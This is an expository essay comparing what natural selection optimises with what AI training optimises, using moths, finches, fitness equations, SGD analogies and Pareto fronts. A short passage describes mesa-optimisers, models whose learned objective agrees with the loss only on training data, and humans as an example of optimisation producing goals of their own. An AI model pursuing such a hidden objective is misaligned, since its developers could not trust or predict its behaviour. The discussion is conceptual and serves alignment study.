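# What evolution optimises and what AI training optimises: are AI objectives narrow or broad?

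## What is being compared when evolution is set beside AI training?

Biological evolution and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) both produce capable systems that nobody designed part by part. Each process makes small changes, keeps those that do better by some measure, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Evolution produced human intelligence, so people who try to predict how AI will develop often treat it as a precedent. Many of them add that the two processes have different objectives, meaning the quantities they tend to increase or reduce. In their view, evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces, which takes many abilities, while developers train an AI model to do well on one narrow measure.

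Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in their environment, and that parents pass on to their offspring some of what made them succeed or fail. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who set them out in 1970. The peppered moth in Britain meets all three. It has a pale form and a dark form, determined largely by a single gene, and birds find one or the other more easily depending on the colour of the bark where the moth rests. Over six years the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 of these moths in an unpolluted garden near Cambridge and checked each morning which had gone. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012), published after his death, reports that 29 per cent of the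 dark moths disappeared (100 of 342), compared with 21 per cent of the pale ones (963 of 4,522). Majerus presumed that predators had eaten the missing moths, and he watched birds take about a quarter of them. Meanwhile, the dark form's share of the local wild population fell from 12 per cent in 2001 to 1 per cent in 2007.

Arthur gives the standard rule for the speed of such a change. If a variant makes up a share p of the population and has an advantage s over its only rival, its share rises in one generation by sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). With s = 0.1, roughly the low end of the per-generation values that Cook and colleagues infer from the moths' decline, a variant that starts at half of the population reaches a little over 52 per cent in the next generation, and these small gains compound. In biology, fitness is the expected contribution to later generations, and a selection pressure is a feature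 of the environment, such as birds that hunt by sight, that makes a trait raise or lower fitness.

Training works on a single model instead of a population. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To make a model that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, developers run labelled pictures through it and compute a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Gradient descent then changes all the parameters slightly, in the direction that most reduces the loss. If raising one parameter by 0.001 would lower the loss by 0.002, for example, the slope is −2. With a step size of 0.01, the method raises that parameter by 0.02, and the loss should fall by about 0.04. The computer updates all the parameters at once and repeats the process many times, each time with a fresh random batch of pictures.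 Each step is written θ → θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in every parameter and η is the step size.

Sometimes developers use a reward instead of a loss. A reward scores an action or an answer, and training works to raise that score. For example, a game-playing program earns reward for winning, and a chat model earns it for answers that human raters prefer. Loss and reward are both training signals, the numbers used to adjust the model. The choice between them is partly a matter of convention. Arthur notes that a biologist could treat minus the loss as a fitness to maximise without changing the procedure.

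Evolution and AI training can both build complicated things because each step keeps most of what earlier steps gained. Arthur illustrates this with the biologist Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock whose 23 lettered wheels must spell a particular phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase. If each correct letter stays in place, the expected time drops to about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order. Arthur notes that natural selection, unlike the lock, has no target. Mutations also arise without regard to whether they will help, whereas in gradient descent the slope of the loss biases every change towards improvement. Arthur compares this with selective breeding.

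### The claim that AI has the narrower objective

The contrast between objectives has mattered most in the debate about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* distinguishes a soft takeoff, over years or decades, from a hard one, over minutes, days or months. In December 2021, a forum post collected the comparisons with evolution that people had made in that debate. It listed seven similarities and seven differences, with objectives among the differences. Its author wrote that AI systems tend to train on specific tasks, such as image classification, and end up with relatively narrow capabilities, while organisms have to handle several tasks, including reasoning, recognising what they see and planning, and need to be more well-rounded to survive.

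The author then complicated the claim by offering two readings of an AI system's objective. For a network that classifies images, the objective might simply be to minimise the loss. On a wider view, AI systems have the objective of being useful to humans, at least if the developers have specified the training signal correctly. The author did not choose between these readings, but "narrow" is an odd word for an AI system's objective on the second.

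The post also lists two weaknesses. First, the contrast might fail if the scaling hypothesis is true, that is, if models keep gaining general abilities as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. The post cites GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do some simple arithmetic although nobody had set it arithmetic as a task. Second, the author asks how anyone knows that a trained system has no sub-objectives of its own. The author rates their certainty that the objectives belong among the differences at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for changing selection pressures and 1 for the order in which abilities appear. An image classifier was a reasonable example of AI when the post appeared, but a language model is a better one now, and much of the disagreement depends on which one is used.

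The answer matters for AI forecasts. Human ancestors became far more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, and some people argue that AI will show a similar burst. That argument, which Richard Ngo examines in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), is weaker if evolution and AI training reward different things. The answer also matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Humans are the standard example of a product of optimisation with goals of its own, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses them to explain how a trained model could come to have an objective other than its loss.

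### The levels at which one can state an objective

"Minimise the loss" and "be useful to humans" can both be true of the same model because they describe it at different levels. The loss is a training signal. Usefulness is an intended objective, which is what the developers want the trained system to do. Computers cannot measure usefulness directly, so developers build the signal from a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a human rating or a passed test. An intermediate level, the task range, is the variety of situations over which training computes the signal. Two developers can use the same loss and train very different models if one trains on photographs of pets and the other on a large part of everything people have written.

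| Level | Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at each step | Births and deaths. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, and nobody computes a score. | A loss to reduce or a reward to increase, which a computer calculates on each batch of examples |
| Task range | Everything that affects survival and reproduction in the places and years in which the organisms live | Whatever the developers include: labelled photographs for a classifier, text on almost every subject for a language model |
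| Intended objective | None, because evolution has no designer | What the developers want, for example correct labels or useful answers |

The usual contrast describes evolution by its range of tasks and AI by its training signal. "An animal must do many things to survive" describes a range of tasks, while "the model only reduces classification error" describes a signal. If we compare the signals, most of the gap disappears, since descendants and errors can both be counted. If we compare the ranges of tasks, the result depends on the AI system. Comparing fitness with usefulness has a different problem, because fitness is a count of births and usefulness is something developers want. Developers can fail to get what they wanted from a model. Evolution cannot fail in that way because it has no intentions, though a species can die out.

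### Four things that "narrow" can describe

Even with the level settled, "narrow" and "broad" remain ambiguous. Someone who calls an objective narrow may mean that its measure is simple, in that a short rule turns any outcome into one number, or that it covers a small range of tasks. "Narrow" can also describe a system's abilities after training, or how much of the world the system's resulting goals take in, if it has any.

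An image classifier is narrow in nearly every respect, which is probably why it makes the contrast look so plain. Its measure is a single error figure, its only task and only ability are to answer one question about one kind of picture, and it has no evident goals. But that ability may not be the one the developers intended. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives the example of a network trained on photographs in which only the dogs are white. The network can reach a low loss by learning that white means dog, so it fits its training data for the wrong reason. It will then misclassify a white cat, which is a failure of generalisation, meaning doing well in situations that differ from those in training.

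A model trained on a simple measure can have broad abilities if the measure is applied to a broad range of tasks. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and the loss is large when it gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. Classifiers commonly use the same kind of loss, so the measure is about as simple in both, although a classifier may choose between "cat" and "dog" while a language model chooses among many thousands of word fragments. But the next fragment may complete a sum, a line of code, a diagnosis or a joke, and predicting all of these well takes more than one skill.

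The goals of a language model are harder to determine. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a possible kind of model, called a mesa-optimiser, that searches for good answers itself, for instance by planning, instead of storing one for each situation. Such a model has its own objective, which needs to agree with the loss only on the training data. Training on next-word prediction could produce a mesa-optimiser, and we could not infer its objective from the simplicity of the loss or the breadth of the text.

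A bird's goals are easier to test, and so is the effect of a changing task. The medium ground finch lives on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island, where it eats small, soft seeds while they last. Bell (2015), in *Every inch a finch*, explains that these seeds run out in a severe drought, and selection then favours birds with beaks stout enough to crack the large, hard seeds that remain. Heavy rain brings back the soft seeds and reverses the advantage. According to *Fluctuating selection*, the population's beaks became deeper across the drought of 1976–77 and returned to roughly their earlier size within a few years of the rains of 1983. The measure of success, leaving descendants, stayed the same throughout, but the task changed without anyone choosing to change it, whereas a developer has to choose to change a training set.

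A finch's task range includes eating seeds, finding a mate, nesting in a cactus and feeding a brood. A finch with this range can still be a specialist. The cactus finch on the same island, for example, has a long, slender beak and lives mainly on the flowers and fruit of the prickly pear.

A bird's goals can be narrower still. Reed warblers feed chicks that beg, and the begging of one common cuckoo chick stimulates them as much as a whole brood of their own, according to earlier work described in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025). The warblers gain no descendants from feeding it. Tian and colleagues expected barn swallows to respond in the same way, and played recorded cuckoo calls beside swallow nests in north-eastern China. During the cuckoo calls, male swallows fed their broods less often than they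 did in silence or during recordings of swallow chicks. So the cuckoo's call does not make every host feed more, but a recording was enough to change how often the males fed their own young, which were in the nest throughout.

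## Does evolution have an objective?

People who compare evolution with AI training usually treat fitness as evolution's objective, the counterpart of a model's loss. Biologists can measure fitness, and selection favours variants with higher fitness. But a loss is also a fixed function of the model's parameters as long as developers don't change the training data, so training minimises the same function throughout. Evolution often has no such fixed function, and biologists disagree about how much that matters.

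### Fitness and inclusive fitness

In the simplest case, an individual's fitness is the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. Suppose an insect that reproduces without mating lays 300 eggs, of which 1 per cent survive. Its fitness is 3. A variant whose eggs survive at a rate of 1.33 per cent has a fitness of 4. If a population starts with ten insects of each type and nothing limits its growth, after seven generations there will be 21,870 ordinary insects and 163,840 of the variant. The ordinary type will have multiplied more than two thousand times, but its share of the population will have fallen from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. For this reason, biologists usually state fitness relative to rivals.

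Fitness refers to the expected number of offspring because the actual number also depends on luck. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, give the example of a forest fire that kills all the deer with a useful new mutation. Biologists use the term genetic drift for such chance changes in a variant's share of the population.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton extended fitness to animals that help or harm each other. Levin and Grafen (2019) explain in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that his inclusive fitness starts from the number of offspring an individual would have if nobody helped or harmed it. It then adds the effects of the individual's own behaviour on everyone's offspring numbers, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness, r, is 1 for oneself, a half for a full sibling, an eighth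 for a cousin and 0 for a random member of the population. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a helpful trait if rb > c, where b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has and c is the number the helper gives up. Selection therefore favours giving up one chick so that a full sister can raise three more, because half of three is more than one, but not doing the same for a cousin, because an eighth of three is less than one.

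### The equations of selection

The most general description of selection is the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any measurable trait of an individual, such as beak depth or whether it carries a certain gene. The average of z is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Fitness is w, and its average is w̄. The covariance Cov(w, z) is the part due to selection, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term, E(wΔz), covers everything else. It is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness.

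If the two insects are again equally common, and z is 1 for the variant and 0 for the ordinary type, average fitness is 3.5 and the covariance is 0.25. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the last term is zero and the variant's share rises by 0.25/3.5, or 7.1 percentage points. If a tenth of the variant's offspring instead mutate back to the ordinary type, selection is just as strong, but mutation cancels most of its effect: the last term becomes −0.2, and the share rises by only 1.4 points.

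The Price equation is exact for any two populations if the members of one can be traced to ancestors in the other. Critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts the word, because the equation only rewrites the total change in a more useful form. Frank also points out that a natural population has no intrinsic measure of fitness. Biologists can work out each type's fitness afterwards, from which individuals left descendants. In AI training, by contrast, the computer has to calculate the loss or reward before it can adjust the model.

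Forty years before Price's equation, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher had published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the version for separate generations that Birch gives in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, it reads:

Δ_F W̄ = σ²_A / W̄

W̄ is mean fitness. The additive genetic variance, σ²_A, is the part of the variance in fitness explained by adding up the average effects of single gene copies, ignoring the effects of particular combinations. The insects inherit everything from one parent, so for them it is the whole variance in fitness, 0.25. The theorem therefore gives a gain of 0.25/3.5, or about 0.071, which matches the actual rise in mean fitness from 3.5 to 3.571.

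The subscript F means that the theorem gives the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if the average effect of each gene copy had stayed the same. Price suggested this reading in 1972, and it makes the theorem exactly true. A variance cannot be negative, so this change is never a decrease. But the real change in mean fitness can be quite different, so the theorem does not prove that selection always raises mean fitness.

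Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, comes closest to the mathematics of AI training:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Now z̄ is a list of average traits, such as beak depth and beak length. The gradient ∇ln W̄ gives the proportional change in mean fitness from a small increase in each average separately. G is a table of the heritable variation in the traits, including how far they vary together.

Lande's equation has the same form as the training step θ → θ − η∇L if we treat −ln W̄ as the loss, with G in place of the step size η, so it is gradient ascent on log mean fitness. One difference is that η is usually a number that developers choose, while G can make steps long in one direction and short in another. If a population has no heritable variation in beak length, selection cannot change beak length, however steep the slope.

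Lande's equation follows from Price's if the trait has a bell-shaped distribution. Moving the centre of the curve slightly to the right changes its height at each point z by a fraction proportional to (z − z̄)/V, where V is the variance. The slope of mean fitness with respect to z̄ is therefore Cov(w, z)/V. Dividing by mean fitness gives the slope of its logarithm, and multiplying by V gives Cov(w, z)/W̄, the selection term in the Price equation. When offspring inherit only part of the variation, G replaces V. The derivation also assumes that the fitness of an individual with a given trait does not depend on other individuals' traits.

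Suppose a finch population has an average beak depth of 10 mm when 11 mm would be best, and that log mean fitness rises by 0.1 for each extra millimetre of average depth. If the heritable variance is 0.8, beaks deepen by 0.08 mm in a generation. If wet years then make 9 mm the best depth, fitness falls as average depth increases, and beaks shrink.

### Evolution as stochastic gradient ascent

The method that AI developers use is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a random batch of examples. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives a close biological counterpart. His model is a large asexual population in which each genotype is a list of continuous numbers, like the parameters of a neural network. In each generation, selection multiplies the individuals at every genotype by their fitness, and mutation then spreads the result out a little in all directions.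 Tracking the whole population is difficult, so Grimmer divides it, purely as bookkeeping, into small bell-shaped groups and follows one of them. To a good approximation, the group's average genotype φ changes as follows:

φ → φ + V∇ln F(φ) + ξ

F is fitness, V is the variance within the group and ξ is random noise. A lineage that starts from one individual has no variance, so selection cannot move it at first. Mutation then adds variance μ² each generation, and the steps grow longer. To keep the group small enough for the approximation to hold, Grimmer repeatedly splits it and continues with a part chosen at random. That part's average differs slightly from the whole group's, and this difference is the noise, which in this model is genetic drift. Its variance must equal the variance that mutation adds, minus any growth in V, so slowing the steps down increases the noise.

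Grimmer shows that SGD and many of the more elaborate training methods faithfully simulate an evolving lineage when they have noise of this kind. Adam, one of the most widely used methods, does so only if its momentum, the part of each step carried over from earlier steps, is changed. The derivation assumes asexual reproduction, mutations of constant average size with no preferred direction, and a log fitness that curves only gently across the group. It also assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on how common its type is. Moths, finches and people reproduce sexually, so the result is at best an analogy for them.

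Kucharavy and colleagues had already proved a simpler equivalence in 2023 for evolutionary algorithms, which are computer programs that improve a model by trying random changes and keeping whatever works. Suppose such a program tries many small changes to the parameters, all within a fixed distance, and keeps the best one. Over a very short distance a smooth surface is nearly flat, so the best point within reach lies straight uphill. As the number of tries goes to infinity and the distance goes to zero, the chosen change converges on a step of SGD. In the underlying biological model, each individual has one copy of each gene, selection is strong, and mutations are rare enough that each can spread through the population before the next one arises.

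The infinite number of tries is a demanding condition. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, a random change to two parameters has a one in four chance of pointing within 45 degrees of the best direction. With 100 parameters the chance is below one in 10¹⁶, and language models have billions of parameters. The proof covers only the limit, but Kucharavy and colleagues argue that neither the infinite population nor the tiny step is necessary in practice, and they test such algorithms on recognising handwritten digits.

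All these results show that a single step of selection moves a population uphill in fitness in much the way that a training step moves a model downhill in loss, but they leave open whether the fitness function stays the same over many steps. In Grimmer's model F can change in every generation, as when each generation of birds meets different predators. This variation acts like the random batches in SGD. But the batches usually come from one data set, so averaging over them gives a fixed loss. If the mix of environments also changes over time, the lineage has no fixed average fitness to climb.

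In a companion paper, *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer accepts that these dynamics single out log fitness as an explicit objective. He sets aside the old debate about purpose in biology. He points out that the update rule determines what a learning process will do, whether or not anyone can write down an objective for it.

### How selection can lower fitness

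Fitness often depends on how common each type is. Suppose that animals meet in random pairs and that each animal either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator can expect 3x offspring and a defector 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors can therefore expect 1 + x more offspring than cooperators, so they spread whatever the value of x. Mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects. If half the population cooperates at the start, selection alone reduces the share of cooperators to 33, 18 and 6 per cent over the next three generations, and mean fitness falls from 2.25 to 1.89, 1.50 and 1.18.

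Fisher's theorem remains true throughout. When half the animals cooperate, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3. The variance is 0.5625, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.25 gives the theorem's gain of 0.25. If those fitnesses stayed fixed as defectors became more common, mean fitness would rise to 2.5. But defectors now meet fewer cooperators to exploit, and cooperators meet more defectors, so the two fitnesses drop to 1 and 2.33. This drop lowers mean fitness by more than the 0.25 that selection added, leaving it at 1.89.

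Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it is common. Among low bushes, a plant that grows a trunk gains light and shades its neighbours. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other, and each has put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit. The trees may leave fewer offspring than the bushes did, even though selection favoured the taller plant at every stage.

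Changes in the environment drove the changes in the peppered moth's colour. When soot blackened the trees around English industrial cities, birds found pale moths more easily, and the dark form spread. When the air became cleaner, pale moths had the advantage and became the common form again. Because the relationship between colour and fitness reversed, selection could favour dark moths for generations, then pale ones, and leave the population much as it had been before the factories came.

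### Does selection maximise anything?

Textbooks on animal behaviour often state that natural selection maximises fitness, but most population geneticists doubt that this can be justified in general. Birch traces part of the disagreement to the word "maximise", which covers four different claims.

| | Once the population has settled | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is in a stable state if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | MAX-B: selection reliably moves the population towards higher mean fitness. |
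| Fitness of each organism | MAX-C: a population is in a stable state if and only if every organism has the fittest form available to it. | MAX-D: selection reliably moves the population towards that state. |

The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to MAX-A and MAX-B, since the population's average fitness falls until it settles at its minimum. It is compatible with MAX-C. Among defectors, a lone cooperator would have no offspring instead of one, so every defector is doing as well as it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In this sense, biologists can still describe an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, even when the whole population does badly.

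Sickle-cell anaemia has the opposite pattern. One copy of the sickle variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause the disease. Suppose that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9 and people with two 0.2. The variant then settles at one ninth of all gene copies. Mean fitness is as high as random mating allows, which satisfies MAX-A. But only about 20 per cent of newborns have one copy, the best combination, so MAX-C fails. Selection cannot give every newborn this combination, because two parents with one copy each can also have children with none or two.

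MAX-B can fail even without frequency dependence. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which selection lowers mean fitness, because sexual reproduction keeps breaking up good combinations. MAX-D fails when types beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can kill ordinary bacteria. Bacteria that make only the antidote then outgrow those that make both, because they don't have to make the poison. Once the poison-making bacteria have gone, ordinary bacteria outgrow the antidote-only ones, and the cycle can start again. Each type is fitter than the one it replaces, but the bacteria never get closer to a best form.

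Birch examines two attempts to rescue a universal principle. The first uses Fisher's theorem to support MAX-B, on the grounds that the partial change the theorem describes is the part due to selection. Birch replies that when selection changes how common genes are, it often changes their effects too, so the part the theorem leaves out is also partly due to selection. Restricting the claim to selection in a constant environment, with the other genes in the population counted as part of that environment, adds nothing to the known cases in which MAX-B holds, because selection changes this environment whenever it acts.

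The other attempt is the biologist Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project, which proves links between the Price equation and the mathematics economists use for rational choice. Every individual has the best available form exactly when selection has no differences to act on and no form missing from the population would do better. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with fitness. Grafen concludes that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". He later proved the links for animals that affect each other, which maximise inclusive fitness.

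The links assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, and that every individual faces the same problem. Grafen's proofs also leave out frequency dependence. Birch's main objection is that the state the links describe need not be stable. If everyone in a population has exactly one copy of the sickle variant, everyone has the best form and selection has nothing to act on. But in the next generation a quarter of the children have no copy and a quarter have two, and mean fitness, calculated from the values above, drops from 1 to 0.775. Grafen has discussed such cases and admits that they raise doubts about what the links mean.

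Birch leaves open the possibility that selection sometimes maximises fitness. Some traits come close to the best that an organism could have, and he suggests looking for the special conditions that made this possible. The theorist Peter Hammerstein offers one possible explanation, comparing evolution to a streetcar. Genetic constraints hold the population at temporary stops until mutations get round them and it reaches a final stop, where each individual's strategy is a best response to the others'. The population can get there if the environment stays the same for long enough.

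### Inclusive fitness as a working assumption

Levin and Grafen accept that nobody has shown that inclusive fitness is maximised in a fully general model. They defend the concept on practical grounds, because it gives researchers a simple way to reason about behaviour, in which an animal should trade its own offspring against a relative's at the rate r. Researchers can test the resulting predictions in the field without knowing which genes are involved, and the predictions apply to many species. *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes a stronger claim within the same tradition, that inclusive fitness is the "design objective" of social adaptation.

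The main technical difficulty is that Hamilton's simple rule applies only when effects add up, and in the prisoner's dilemma above they do not. A cooperator has one fewer offspring than a defector would if the partner defects (0 instead of 1), but two fewer if the partner cooperates (3 instead of 5). If we take the cost and benefit from an encounter with a defector (c = 1 and b = 4), Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation will spread when relatedness is above a quarter. But if we count offspring directly, with relatives meeting more often than chance, rare cooperators need a relatedness above a third to spread and above a half to take over completely. If two cooperators had 4 offspring each instead of 3, the effects would add up and the threshold would be exactly a quarter.

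Some theorists therefore prefer plain offspring number, which predicts genetic change in a wider range of models. Levin and Grafen reply that an animal's offspring number depends partly on its partners' genes, which it cannot alter, so we cannot infer from offspring number what the animal's behaviour should look designed to achieve. Inclusive fitness, by contrast, counts only what the animal itself causes. Levin and Grafen (2021, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*) re-examine models in which others had looked for, but not found, maximisation of inclusive fitness. They conclude that those analyses had not used Hamilton's definition. With his definition and an assumption about how behaviours mix, inclusive fitness is maximised in these models.

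The argument is still going on. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help and harm that an individual receives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, object that this credits the same offspring to both the helper and the animal it helped. They also call the idea that organisms seem designed to maximise fitness an "incredibly useful approximation", which is a weaker claim than a law and is compatible with most of what Birch argues. A field biologist can use the approximation for a trait that evolved under steady conditions, but it gives much less support to the claim that evolution as a whole has been maximising one thing.

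### Is fitness the target or only a measure?

Some people in the debate about AI alignment go further and argue that selection targets traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours each trait. For example, a breeder who wants pale moths might have 100 moths, of which 36 are pale and have two copies of a gene for paleness, 48 are intermediate and have one copy, and 16 are dark and have none. She breeds from all the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies, the 120 copies of the pale gene become 5,400 and the 80 copies of the dark gene become 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore 45 and 32.5 new copies per original copy, and the pale gene's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent.

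Mean fitness also rises. Under the same rules, the breeder would use about 84 per cent of the next generation, up from 80. But she was breeding for pale moths, and it would be odd to say she was breeding for fitness, because whichever type she chose would have been the fitter one. The arithmetic is the same if birds remove the same moths instead. On this view, evolution selected for pale moths, then dark ones, then pale ones again, but never for fitness as such. An AI classifier is different because its developers keep selecting for the same thing.

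The usual reply is that the breeder picks a colour on a whim and her choice makes that colour fit, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because moths with it survive and reproduce more often on the local bark. "Survive and reproduce here" can therefore be a single criterion that applied before, during and after the pollution. One could even write it as a long list of conditions, such as dark wings for dark bark and pale wings for pale bark. Some mammals carry out part of such a list themselves by growing a thick coat only in winter.

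The traits reading is right about the mechanism. Birds eat the moths they can see, and nothing calculates the moths' fitness. It is also the better guide to what an organism will be like, because selection can only build particular colours, organs and drives that helped under past conditions. But it goes too far if it treats the selected traits as a random series. Someone who knew about the birds and the soot could predict the next change in wing colour, which they could not do if they knew only that selection had favoured pale wings, then dark, then pale again.

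The single criterion explains those changes, but it stays constant only because the word "here" covers everything that varies, including the rest of the population. As the defectors show, the criterion does not give us a quantity that must be higher at the end than at the beginning. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes fitness as a measure of how traits spread from fitness as a goal that explains how an organism's parts work together. The measure applies wherever there is selection, while the goal is an interpretation that works best under the kind of conditions Birch wants biologists to look for.

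Evolution therefore has a constant rule for which variants spread at each step, but no fixed function that must rise over the long run. Training an image classifier on a fixed data set involves both. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself is closer to evolution, because a tactic that wins early in training can lose later, once its opponents have learned to counter it. Its developers can still test this month's version against last month's to see which wins. We cannot run that test on the moths, because which colour is better depends on the trees they rest on.

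## Does fitness require an organism to be good at many tasks?

To leave descendants, an animal has to find food, avoid predators, find a mate and often raise its young. People who call fitness a broad objective usually have this list in mind. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013), in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, write the idea as a formula:

F(v) = f_h(p₁(v), p₂(v), …, p_k(v))

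Here v lists an animal's measurable traits, such as the depth and length of its beak, and each p is its performance at one of k tasks, such as cracking hard seeds. The function f_h combines these performances into fitness, F, in a niche h, which is a habitat and a way of living in it. The performances do not depend on the niche, because a given beak cracks seeds equally well on every island. But f_h does depend on the niche, because cracking matters more where hard seeds are the main food. The theory's only assumption about f_h is that better performance at any task raises fitness if the other performances stay the same.

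### The best compromises between tasks

Usually no set of traits is best for every task. A deep beak is good for cracking hard seeds, and a long, slender one is good for reaching into cactus flowers. If one type of bird is better than another at every task, it is fitter in every niche, and selection tends to remove the other type. The types that remain after all such inferior types are gone form the Pareto front. A bird on the front can become better at one task only by becoming worse at another.

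The best set of traits for a single task is called its archetype. If performance at each task falls with distance from its archetype on a chart of the traits, the front for two tasks is the straight line between their archetypes. For example, suppose the archetypes are 10 units apart. A bird on the line, 4 units from the first archetype, is 6 units from the second. A bird 3 units directly to the side of that point is 5 units from the first archetype and about 6.7 from the second, by Pythagoras's theorem, so it is worse at both tasks. A bird on the line can move closer to one archetype only by moving away from the other.

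With three tasks, the front is a filled triangle with an archetype at each corner, because any point outside the triangle is farther from all three corners than the nearest point inside it. With four tasks, it is a tetrahedron. These shapes do not depend on how many traits biologists measure, so even data on many traits should lie on a simple shape. In practice, one task may depend mostly on beak depth and another mostly on beak length. Sheftel and colleagues prove that the edges then curve, usually only slightly. They fitted a triangle with curved edges by hand to the wing shapes and body masses of 108 bat species.

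The same laboratory had already found a triangle in five beak and body measurements of Darwin's ground finches. Two dimensions, which roughly correspond to body size and beak shape, accounted for 99 per cent of the variation. When the researchers shuffled the traits among the birds, fewer than one in 10,000 shuffled data sets fitted a triangle as well as the real data did. The species nearest the corners were the cactus finch, the large ground finch (which crushes large, hard seeds) and the small ground finch (which eats small, soft ones). The species in between combined these ways of feeding.

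A triangle can also appear without selection, because related species resemble one another. *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* simulated 100 family trees of 100 species each, with traits that changed at random. ParTI, the laboratory's program for finding Pareto fronts, reported a significant front in 75 of the 100 trees. When all the species were equally related, it reported none.

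Adler, Tendler and colleagues, members of the laboratory, called the criticism baseless in their reply, *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*. That is too strong, since they confirm that random change along a family tree can produce a false positive in the original test. But they also offer a stricter test, which shuffles traits only between the closest relatives. Data on the shells of ammonites, an extinct group of molluscs, passed it (P = 0.012), as did data on the body mass and lifespan of mammals (P = 0.024). The ammonite result has further support because one mass extinction left only five genera alive and another left only two, and each time the survivors' descendants spread out to fill the same triangle. The reply gives no such result for the finches, whose triangle is plausible mainly because the birds at its corners have such different diets.

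Even if the theory is right about all these animals, it does not imply that selection favours generalists. A specialist at a corner of the triangle is on the front, as is a generalist in the middle. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* notes that biologists can work out the front without knowing the exact fitness function, but that this function determines which point on it selection will favour.

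### Averages and products

Suppose a specialist succeeds at three tasks with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and an all-rounder succeeds at each with probability 0.6. If fitness depends on the average, the specialist is slightly ahead, with 0.63 against 0.60. Fitness could depend on the average if the tasks were three ways of getting food and a good harvest from one made up for a poor harvest from another. But if the tasks are to survive a cold winter, a drought and a hawk, the animal has to succeed at all three. If the dangers are independent, its chance of doing so is the product of the probabilities, which is 0.081 for the specialist and 0.216 for the all-rounder.

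Both rules satisfy the assumption about f_h, since a higher probability of success at any task raises both the average and the product. An extra 0.1 adds about 0.03 to the average, whichever task improves. Under the product, selection is strongest on the weakest ability, because an extra 0.1 on the specialist's worst task doubles its chance of survival, from 0.081 to 0.162, while an extra 0.1 on one of its best tasks only raises the chance to 0.09.

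The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* (2025) that animals experience more pressure for general intelligence than language models do. Animals live among opponents and face many tasks, and "failing at any task means death", which fits the product. A language model does not die when it fails at a task, and Karpathy thinks this helps explain why its abilities are so uneven. His example is counting the letter r in "strawberry". In training, a failure increases the loss or reduces the reward, but developers usually average these signals over many examples, so one task contributes only its share of the average.

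Karpathy is right about the direction of the effect, but his argument also requires animals to meet the task. If only one in ten animals ever meets the hawk, the specialist's chance of not being killed by it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.91, and the all-rounder's is 0.96. The specialist is then far ahead overall:

| | Success rates | Average | Chance of surviving if all meet the hawk | Chance of surviving if one in ten meets the hawk |
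|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.081 | 0.74 |
| All-rounder | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.35 |

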